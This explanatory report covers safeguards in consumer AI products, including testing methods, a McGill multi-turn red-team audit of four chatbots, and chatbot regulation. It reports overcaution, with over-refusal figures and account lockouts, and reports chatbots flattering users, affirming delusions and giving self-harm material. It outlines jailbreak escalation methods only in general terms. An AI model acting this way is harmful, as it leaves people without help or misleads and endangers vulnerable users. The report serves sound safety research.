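# Safeguards in consumer AI products: the harms they target and what happens when they are weakened or removed

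## What safeguards are and how they are tested

Consumer AI products let the general public use AI models. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, image generators, companion apps in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, talking toys, and tools that imitate a voice. Almost all of them have safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that serves to prevent a specific harm, whether it is in the model, in the product around it, or in the way the product reaches its users. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to poison someone, an app's check of a user's age, and an online store's refusal to list a program that digitally undresses people in photographs.

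Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily, though some laws now require them. The quality of the measures varies widely between products, but users can rarely tell the difference because chat windows look much alike.

### One request on its way through a product

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot app how many tablets of a common painkiller would kill a person. The app may have several separate safeguards meant to keep it from giving a usable answer.

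The earliest safeguard took effect when the developer chose the text and pictures the model learned from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, concludes that filtering this training data is effective against some unwanted abilities. Image generators are the clearest example, since a model that has learned from pictures of naked people is easier to use for making fake nudes. Filtering would do little for the painkiller question, because nurses and parents need the same toxicity figures.

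The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers use human judgements of good and bad answers to teach the model to decline certain requests. They also train it to resist known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a refusal. Because people tend to reward agreeable answers, models also learn sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth. The training can be shallow. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that it mainly shapes the opening words of a reply and may fail over a long conversation.

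The company that runs the app then adds a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's message. These might include taking special care with anyone who seems young. Separate programs called classifiers sort text or images into permitted and forbidden kinds. One can stop the teenager's question before the model receives it, and another can cut off the answer partway through. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

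Product rules govern how a person uses the app more than the text of the conversation. Age assurance, any method of estimating or checking whether someone is an adult, determines which version of the app a teenager gets, and parental controls may limit it further. Crisis referrals show a helpline number, break reminders interrupt long sessions, and bans shut out accounts that keep breaking the rules. Age assurance is weaker than the name suggests. Steel and colleagues found that none of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI verified age at sign-up in mid-2026. OpenAI instead estimates age from signals such as usage patterns and the time of day, and lets a misclassified adult regain full access with a selfie or an identity document. None of the four companies publishes error rates for its age estimates.

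The last safeguard described here is control over distribution, which determines whether the teenager can get the app at all. App stores can refuse or remove a product, payment firms can stop handling its subscriptions, and websites that host downloadable models can take one down. Users can often get around these measures. When the companion app SpicyChat lost its place in Apple's App Store, its users could still reach the same companions through a web browser, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how such services get interrupted.

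### How a safeguard comes to be missing

An AI product can run without any of these measures. A provider may remove a safeguard from a product already on sale by loosening a content rule or replacing the underlying model. It may also never build one, either to save money or because the lack of limits is a selling point. The term "less-supervised provider" means any company, developer or individual offering an AI product with fewer safeguards, or less outside oversight, than the large mainstream providers.

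Safeguards that a downstream developer leaves out are harder to see. A downstream developer builds its own product, such as a toy or a companion app, on another company's model, which it reaches through an API (a connection between software systems). The product inherits the model's refusal training, but the developer has to add its own age checks, system prompt and crisis messages because those in the model maker's app don't carry over automatically.

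Open-weight models raise a different problem because their parameters, or weights, are free to download, so anyone with the hardware can run the models and retrain them to stop refusing. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them, and that outsiders can hardly monitor what happens to them afterwards. Finally, a laboratory may switch a safeguard off on purpose, as in the biological-weapons trials that used helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse.

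### What each kind of test can prove

In the simplest test, evaluators send a model a list of forbidden requests, one at a time, and count the refusals. The test is easy to repeat and good for comparing models on identical wording. But it doesn't measure whether a user who is refused could succeed by rephrasing the request or breaking it into steps that look harmless.

Simulated long conversations get closer to real use. A second AI model plays the user, often with a written personality and a problem, and keeps talking. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a mental-health study, researchers wrote 30 user profiles and ran each three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Such simulations can catch a chatbot that responds safely at first but not later, though they cannot reproduce the oddness of real people. *SIM-UT* (2026),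 which describes simulated patients for medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that live monitoring remains necessary.

Most such tests go through the API because it is quick and cheap, but the results may not match those from the chatbot interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and changing the available settings did not reliably close the gap. Their questions mostly tested general ability, with some on bias and sycophancy, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about refusals.

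*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot behaviour directly in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science. ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, treating a delusion as true) through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. The newer ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API, though the gap was smaller, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction to API results to predict how a model will behave in the app.

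This is why researchers run deployed-product audits, which test the product that the public uses. They open accounts and type into the app, or have software do it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, left the hidden system prompts unchanged to test each version as users get it. An audit can establish what a product will produce, but it seldom reveals which safeguard was responsible, and its results go out of date with the next release.

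A before-and-after comparison examines one product on either side of a change, such as when the company tightened Grok's image editing on X. It can sometimes isolate the effect of a safeguard on real users, but other things change as well. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. Someone could have attributed that reversal to a new safeguard when an update to the model may have caused it.

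Randomised trials deal with that problem by assigning participants to groups by chance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to one of three chatbot models or to a control group, and gave them medical scenarios to work through. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone named the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Participants often left out details, and the models sometimes misled them. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that neither benchmarks nor simulated users had predicted these difficulties.

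The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and the exact gap may well have changed. The trial also varied access to a chatbot, whereas a trial of a safeguard would give two groups the same chatbot, one with the safeguard and one without. Such a trial is easy to arrange for a break reminder, but withholding a safeguard from suicidal teenagers would be indefensible, which is one reason the evidence on the gravest harms is of the weakest kinds.

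### The McGill audit of four chatbots

Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal published the fullest recent audit of deployed products on 25 June 2026. They took their list of harms from Bill C-34, an online-safety bill that the Canadian government had introduced that month. Of the bill's seven categories, they left out child sexual abuse material because of its legal status and tested the other six: intimate images made without consent, bullying of children, inducing children to harm themselves, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism.

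From these they drew ten specific goals, such as obtaining self-harm methods for someone who presents as a teenager. An open-source AI model played the attacker. It opened with a harmless topic and pushed towards the goal over as many as 20 turns. A different model judged each reply on three points: whether the chatbot refused (*r*, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), how convincing the reply was (*c*, from 1 to 5) and how specific (*s*, also 1 to 5). The score was

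(1 − *r*) × (*c* + *s* − 2) / 8

so that any refusal scores 0 and a perfect harmful answer scores 1. An attack succeeded at 0.75, the score for a reply that rates 4 on both scales. Ten goals in English and French, three attempts at each, and seven ways into the products made 420 conversations. The attacker succeeded in 145 of them, or 35%.

That average conceals the result that matters. Each figure below rests on 60 conversations.

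| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded on the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

Claude and Meta AI reached similar numbers, but Claude's model refused requests itself, while Meta AI relied on a classifier that shut down 87% of the conversations, usually at the harmless opening message. Gemini's website added no visible protection to a permissive model. ChatGPT's website did better than its API, but the free test account on the website mostly got a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so the audit cannot show whether the improvement came from added safeguards or the change of model.

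When the same attack was repeated, some attempts succeeded and others failed in 27% of the combinations of goal, language and entry point tested, and in half of them for Gemini. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. The chatbots offered a helpline or similar resource in only 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations, nearly always within the first four turns, and in three of those 49 they still produced the harmful material.

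Google released a new Gemini model during the study, and the team reran all its API attacks on Gemini. The overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful attempts to get bullying messages aimed at a child rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance alone, and a regulator who looked only at the overall rate would have missed them.

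The audit simulates a determined user with some skill at manipulation, so its percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary person is to encounter harmful content. The team also did not count how often the products refused harmless requests. Meta AI might have done worst on that measure, because its classifier sometimes locked the test account out for 24 hours after an innocent first message. Steel and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that companies lose annoyed customers when their products are too cautious, whereas no comparable pressure pushes them to be safer. This is a strong argument, but Meta AI's lockouts suggest that market pressure does not correct over-caution very quickly.

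### The cost of false alarms

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and any safeguard that can refuse requests risks it. Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 100 of them dangerous, a classifier that caught 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.05% of the rest would block about 500 harmless messages. More than four in five of the messages it blocked would be harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, it would block about 40,000 harmless messages.

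Both rates are realistic. In a month-long test on real traffic to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so the false alarm rate was even lower. In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of a new classifier blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% of ordinary harmless queries on average. On two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, two competing classifiers wrongly flagged 17% and 22%. Differences in traffic and in lists of forbidden content probably explain much of the gap between Anthropic's figure and the others.

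A fair test counts both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first measure but badly on the second.

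A chatbot does little harm by refusing a crime novelist, but it can do more by refusing someone who needs help. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, and showed each of them two or three invented messages from a child with real chatbot replies. The practitioners regarded refusal as potentially harmful, because a child who has finally asked for help and gets turned away may not ask again. One called it "a missed opportunity". Many benchmarks, however, count a refusal as the safe answer.

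They were just as critical of some of the replies that did engage. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested some in a cheerful tone. A content filter would not flag such a list. Cha and colleagues call this the gap between surface-level safety, the absence of forbidden content, and practical safety, which depends on whether the reply is likely to leave the child better or worse off. Most participants wanted the chatbot to ask questions and steer the child to a trusted adult, though they disagreed about particular replies, and one pointed out that a parent may be the source of the danger. The interviews, held in the summer of 2025, used single exchanges and recorded professionals' judgements about what would happen to a child, not measured outcomes. They still undermine any ranking of products based on refusals alone.

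Blanket bans can do similar harm. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, some users accepted limits for minors but objected to losing the whole service. One had relied on the app to manage their mental health.

### From a harmful output to an injured person

An AI product leads to injury in several steps. It generates a harmful output, the output reaches someone it can hurt or someone willing to use it against others, and a person is then harmed. Some cases drop out at each step, and how many do depends on the type of harm. A fake nude of a schoolgirl can injure her as soon as classmates see it, whereas instructions for a bomb require a reader with the intent, materials and competence to follow them.

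Almost every test described above measures outputs. Steel and colleagues rank a pointer to a deepfake tool as less dangerous than a usable list of self-harm methods, which seems right if only the text itself is being ranked. But the pointer may have been all that the classmate needed to make a deepfake of the girl in the photograph.

Evidence on the later steps is thin. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* said it was "often uncertain" how well current measures prevent harm. In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards had improved and that attacks on them succeeded less often, though still at a high rate. They named the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key problem for governments. Secrecy is part of the cause, since developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards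 and monitoring.

Displacement, in which users move to another product after one tightens its safeguards, also makes safeguards harder to evaluate. If everyone who wanted what the safeguard blocks gets it elsewhere, the safeguard has improved one company's record but protected nobody, and it may even do harm if the new product is worse. If most of them give up, the safeguard has worked, even though laxer products remain easy to find.

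There are signs that when AI companion apps add restrictions, some users look for more permissive apps and others lose interest. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found users asking one another for more permissive apps after services such as Character.AI and Replika restricted sexual or violent role-play. Several left a particular app but kept using AI companions. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a former heavy user who had spent more than ten hours a day on Character.AI and found that it "lost its spark" after new restrictions. People who gradually stop using these apps have little reason to post about it, so Reddit posts are evidence that some users switch apps but can't be used to estimate how common switching is.

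## The harms regulators have named and the duties they impose

Legislators have mostly regulated AI products one harm at a time, often after a scandal or a death. A provider's duties therefore depend on what the product can do, who uses it and where those users live. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026. California and New York have each passed two laws on companion chatbots, and the second law in each state has not yet taken effect.

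| Harm | Jurisdiction and law | Duty | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without consent; child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | EU, AI Act | Not to sell or use a system for making such material, or sell one without reasonable safety measures | Providers and professional users | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
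| Publication of intimate images without consent | US, Take It Down Act | Not to publish them; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Anyone who publishes; platforms for users' content | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child; civil penalties for platforms | 19 May 2025; removal duty 19 May 2026 |
| Illegal content; pornography seen by children | UK, Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce risks; check ages for pornography | Social platforms, search services, pornography services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In stages during 2025 |
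| Sexual and self-harm content reaching children | Australia, online safety codes | Keep such content from children, with age checks | AI companions, among other services | A$49.5 million | 9 March 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | California, SB 243 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | Companion chatbot operators | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
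| Self-harm, sexual talk, manipulation and dependence among children | California, Adam's Law | Assess risks, restrict default settings, take measures against 14 behaviours, pass to outside audits | Operators that admit children | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| Dependence, flattery, posing as a human or a professional | New York, S9051B | Not to offer 12 features to children or to users of unknown age | Chatbot operators | $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
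| Fraud and deception with generated media | EU, AI Act | Mark output as AI-generated in machine-readable form | Providers of generative AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | The largest AI developers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |

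### Sexual images

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI systems. Its new ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The text reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) requires explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation", so someone who posts a beach photograph has not agreed to an undressed version of it. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

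PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the political deal behind the ban, lists three ways a company can break it: putting a system on the EU market in order to make such material, putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures against it, or using somebody else's system to make it. The second is the main concern for providers of mainstream image generators. The law firm Paul, Weiss says it applies where the forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", so it presumably doesn't cover a provider whose model produced one such picture that nobody can get again. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Guidance on what else counts is still in draft, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on it until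 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", its term for a professional user, excludes personal use. A pupil who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore subject to national criminal law rather than the AI Act.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with distribution, requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users must also assess and reduce the risks they create. Fines for violations can reach 6% of turnover. On the day the ban began, the Commission used this law to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps.

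American federal law also focuses on distribution. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act's 48-hour removal rule. Someone who makes a fake nude but shows it to nobody does not commit this offence. The company behind the app has no removal duty unless it also runs a service where users share content.

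Britain has since made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, noted in a statement on 3 February 2026 that the change would take effect three days later. The same statement described a large gap in the Online Safety Act, which regulates services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexual deepfakes from the Grok chatbot, but it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images.

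The gap extends beyond images. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm in a private conversation, without searching the web, the Act's duties on illegal content and children's safety would not apply. Ofcom said only the government and Parliament could change this, and that ministers were looking at how to regulate chatbots.

### Suicide and self-harm

American states agree more about suicide than about any other chatbot harm. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion-chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require the operator to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the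 user to crisis services, and most make this a condition of offering the chatbot.

California's SB 243, a typical example, requires the operator to maintain a protocol to keep its product from producing suicide or self-harm content, include a crisis referral in that protocol, and publish the details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

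A referral alone is a modest safeguard because a chatbot can show a helpline and still produce the harmful material, as happened in the McGill audit. Oregon's law comes closest to addressing this. Tobey and colleagues report that it requires additional intervention, based on clinical best practice, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

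California's second law, SB 1119, adds duties towards children. It is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is looser. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. If an operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for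 at least three years.

China's internet regulator proposed more direct intervention in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025 and open for comment until late January 2026. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, staff would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion.

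### Companionship, flattery and sexual talk

California and New York both treat some kinds of chatbot warmth as harmful to children, but they regulate it differently. Adam's Law applies to operators that admit children and focuses on settings and reasonable precautions. By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and over, the law allows some stored conversations and limited memory.

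The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 behaviours. These include sexual material, romantic interest in the child, claims to be sentient, discouraging the child from taking breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A chatbot may praise a child, but not in a way that is excessive and out of proportion to the context.

New York's law contains no such allowance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it unlawful to offer twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to a child. Several match California's list, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and pressure to keep conversations secret. Others would affect almost any chatbot conversation. A chatbot may not present an output as its personal opinion, engage in "flattery or sycophancy", ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or imply any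 personal or professional relationship with the user. The operator also may not let engagement take priority over safety guardrails.

Another item on the list could make children less safe. It bars the chatbot from using information about a child's health or personal life that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would prevent the chatbot from considering a suicidal remark from the day before, although Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to act on repeated warning signs of this kind. California avoided the problem by excluding information necessary for the child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's text has no equivalent exception, though the state's attorney general can issue regulations and could perhaps soften the effect.

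The New York definition is also broader. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose products. New York's law covers any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, and it exempts a customer-service or research tool only if the tool cannot respond on other topics. It therefore seems to cover a coding assistant that will also talk about a break-up.

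California may have left a temporary gap in its protections for children. SB 243 required operators to remind users they knew were minors to take a break every three hours, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Adam's Law repeals those duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties that replace them start on 1 July. On the face of the text, children lose these protections for six months. New York's law also takes effect on 1 January, though that date is not certain. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an article based on the bill, notes that a news report gave 1 June and that the governor's approval memo may change the date.

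All the laws in Tobey and colleagues' count except New York's first law and Rhode Island's have extra protections for minors. These usually require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and tricks to prolong use. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors.

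### Deception, fraud and weapons

All twelve state laws require a companion chatbot's operator to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Washington's law also requires the operator to prevent the chatbot from explicitly claiming to be human, to adults as well as children. Several of the laws forbid companion chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals, and at least eight other state laws deal specifically with AI therapy. Colorado extends the ban to chatbots that pose as other health care providers, dietitians or lawyers.

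Fraud law mostly punishes the swindler, whatever tools they used. The EU's marking rule is one of the few rules that place a duty on the maker of the AI system. A machine-readable mark can help a platform recognise a cloned voice or fake photograph as artificial, but it won't help a person who hears the voice on an ordinary telephone call. Criminals can also choose tools that leave no mark.

The rules on weapons apply to a handful of companies. California's SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking its published commitments. New York and Illinois have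 passed similar laws. These laws do little to restrict a small company that removes the refusals from somebody else's model.

### Proof that a safeguard works

Most of these rules require companies to have a safeguard, but far fewer require them to show that it prevents harm. For example, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including how many crisis referrals they issued. A high number could mean that the chatbot detects distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that it shows the helpline to people who don't need it. The count also leaves out suicidal users the system missed.

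Adam's Law requires an operator to summarise its evaluations of each harm the law covers, and describe its methods, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. By January 2028, it must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use its safety controls.

The law requires independent audits from 2029, normally every two years. The auditor must document the tests that the operator ran on its safeguards, but the law sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of suicidal messages that a classifier may miss. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report, with redactions, only for cause. The enacted law lacks the yearly audits and the access to anonymised audit data for qualified researchers that were in AB 2023,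 a parallel bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in April 2026.

New York requires no audit or published test. A company may be liable if its chatbot produces the forbidden output, however carefully the company tested it. This liability gives companies a strong reason to make their safeguards work, but it suits chatbots poorly because their responses are unpredictable, as the McGill audit showed. The law does not specify whether one stray compliment to a 15-year-old counts as a prohibited design feature, or how many it would take.

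### Small, foreign and open-weight providers

Legally, providers can rarely avoid these rules by being based elsewhere. The EU ban covers any system on the EU market, wherever its provider is based. New York's attorney general can sue people outside the state if the user was in New York. Collecting a fine from an anonymous developer abroad is much harder, which is one reason the EU also pressures app stores and search engines.

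Some of the laws treat small firms more lightly. Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, but operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032. This delay probably covers most companies that make only companion apps. The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the cap is the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million can therefore be fined at most €70,000, although regulators can also order it off the market.

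Open-weight models are the most difficult case. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from its list of banned practices. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, argued while the ban was under negotiation that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final wording on reasonable safety measures partly addresses this concern. But a filter that a user can delete in a minute may not count as reasonable, and a developer can do little more once the weights are public. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model on its own as only a component of a system, so it is arguable whether the ban covers someone who uploads only weights.

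The American chatbot laws place their duties on the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to users. This makes sense for downstream developers, who control the safeguards in their own apps. But when a teenager downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, there may be no operator to hold those duties.

### The dispute over age checks and bans

Protections for children require some way of telling who is a child, and the new laws make operators responsible for this. In California, operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's version. In New York, operators may offer the twelve features only to users they have verified are adults, so an adult who refuses the check gets a more restricted chatbot.

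In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against age checks for all users and bans for children. Ambrose says that the checks inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information, and that bans cut children off from useful tools. ITIF prefers a "child flag", a setting that a parent turns on once on a phone or computer to identify the user to every app as under age. Ambrose also opposes legal time limits and thinks legislators treat sycophancy as a scapegoat, but supports parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide.

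California's system is closer to the child flag than this criticism implies. As Eichen and Leong explain, an operating system will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age bracket to each app. The two systems differ mainly over children whose parents do nothing. A chatbot would treat them as adults under ITIF's voluntary flag, whereas California's law requires it to treat a user of unknown age as a child. California's default inconveniences adults, but it seems better because the children with the least parental supervision may well need the safeguard most.

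The privacy objection is stronger where the phone can't help check age, for instance when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. California's proposed rules allow facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether a user is a minor, but they don't let users simply state their age. New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also delete the data immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. These limits reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't remove the discomfort of scanning one's face before asking a chatbot about an illness.

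Free-speech objections may prove harder to answer. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, reasoning that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them. Most of what a chatbot writes is not obscene, even for children, so the ruling offers less support for restrictions on opinions and compliments. Vague wording makes the problem worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, said in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

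Business groups had objected to the bill's breadth before it passed. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and voice assistants that posed none of the harms at issue. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, replied in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. His reply supports regulating chatbots that discuss suicide with children, but it doesn't justify covering coding assistants.

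EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the European ban is meant to address real harms, but argues that legislators rushed it into a package of amendments when the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibitions. The late guidelines partly support that complaint.

A broader argument is that governments should enforce existing law before adding to it. Consumer-protection law already forbids deceptive claims about safety, and eight American states relied on it to sue OpenAI in October 2026. Negligence law already lets injured people sue. Ambrose adds that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork that is expensive to follow and does little for children. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury, and the claimant may have to prove that the chatbot caused it, which is especially difficult after a suicide.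 A duty to maintain a crisis protocol applies before anyone is hurt. Existing law can also fail to cover a product, as Ofcom found with standalone Grok. The argument is therefore stronger against New York's ban on flattery, where the harm is diffuse and the wording vague, than against a crisis protocol, which twelve states have agreed on.

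## Grok's image editing on X

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people in record numbers. Estimates for the worst days range from 1.8 million to 3 million images, including some of children. X tightened its rules while researchers were still counting, so this is one of the few cases measured both before and after a change in safeguards.

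Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. In January 2026 xAI also owned X. xAI has since become a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use Grok in its app, on its website, in a chat tab inside X, or by mentioning the account @grok, which replies publicly. Researchers know most about the @grok account because they can see its posts.

### From "Spicy Mode" to the January limits

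In August 2025 xAI introduced "Spicy Mode", which let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. On X, users increasingly asked Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and these requests multiplied throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. On about 29 December, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures already on the platform. Two days later he shared Grok's picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

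On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the Grok account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The chatbot normally writes that account's posts, so the admission is weaker evidence than a company statement would be. Around 4 January, according to its lawyers, xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children.

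On 9 January (8 January in American reports), X restricted image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The account could still undress people in images, as the technology site Futurism pointed out. AI Forensics found that verified users had requested 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January, X said it would use technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

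### Plain requests and public replies

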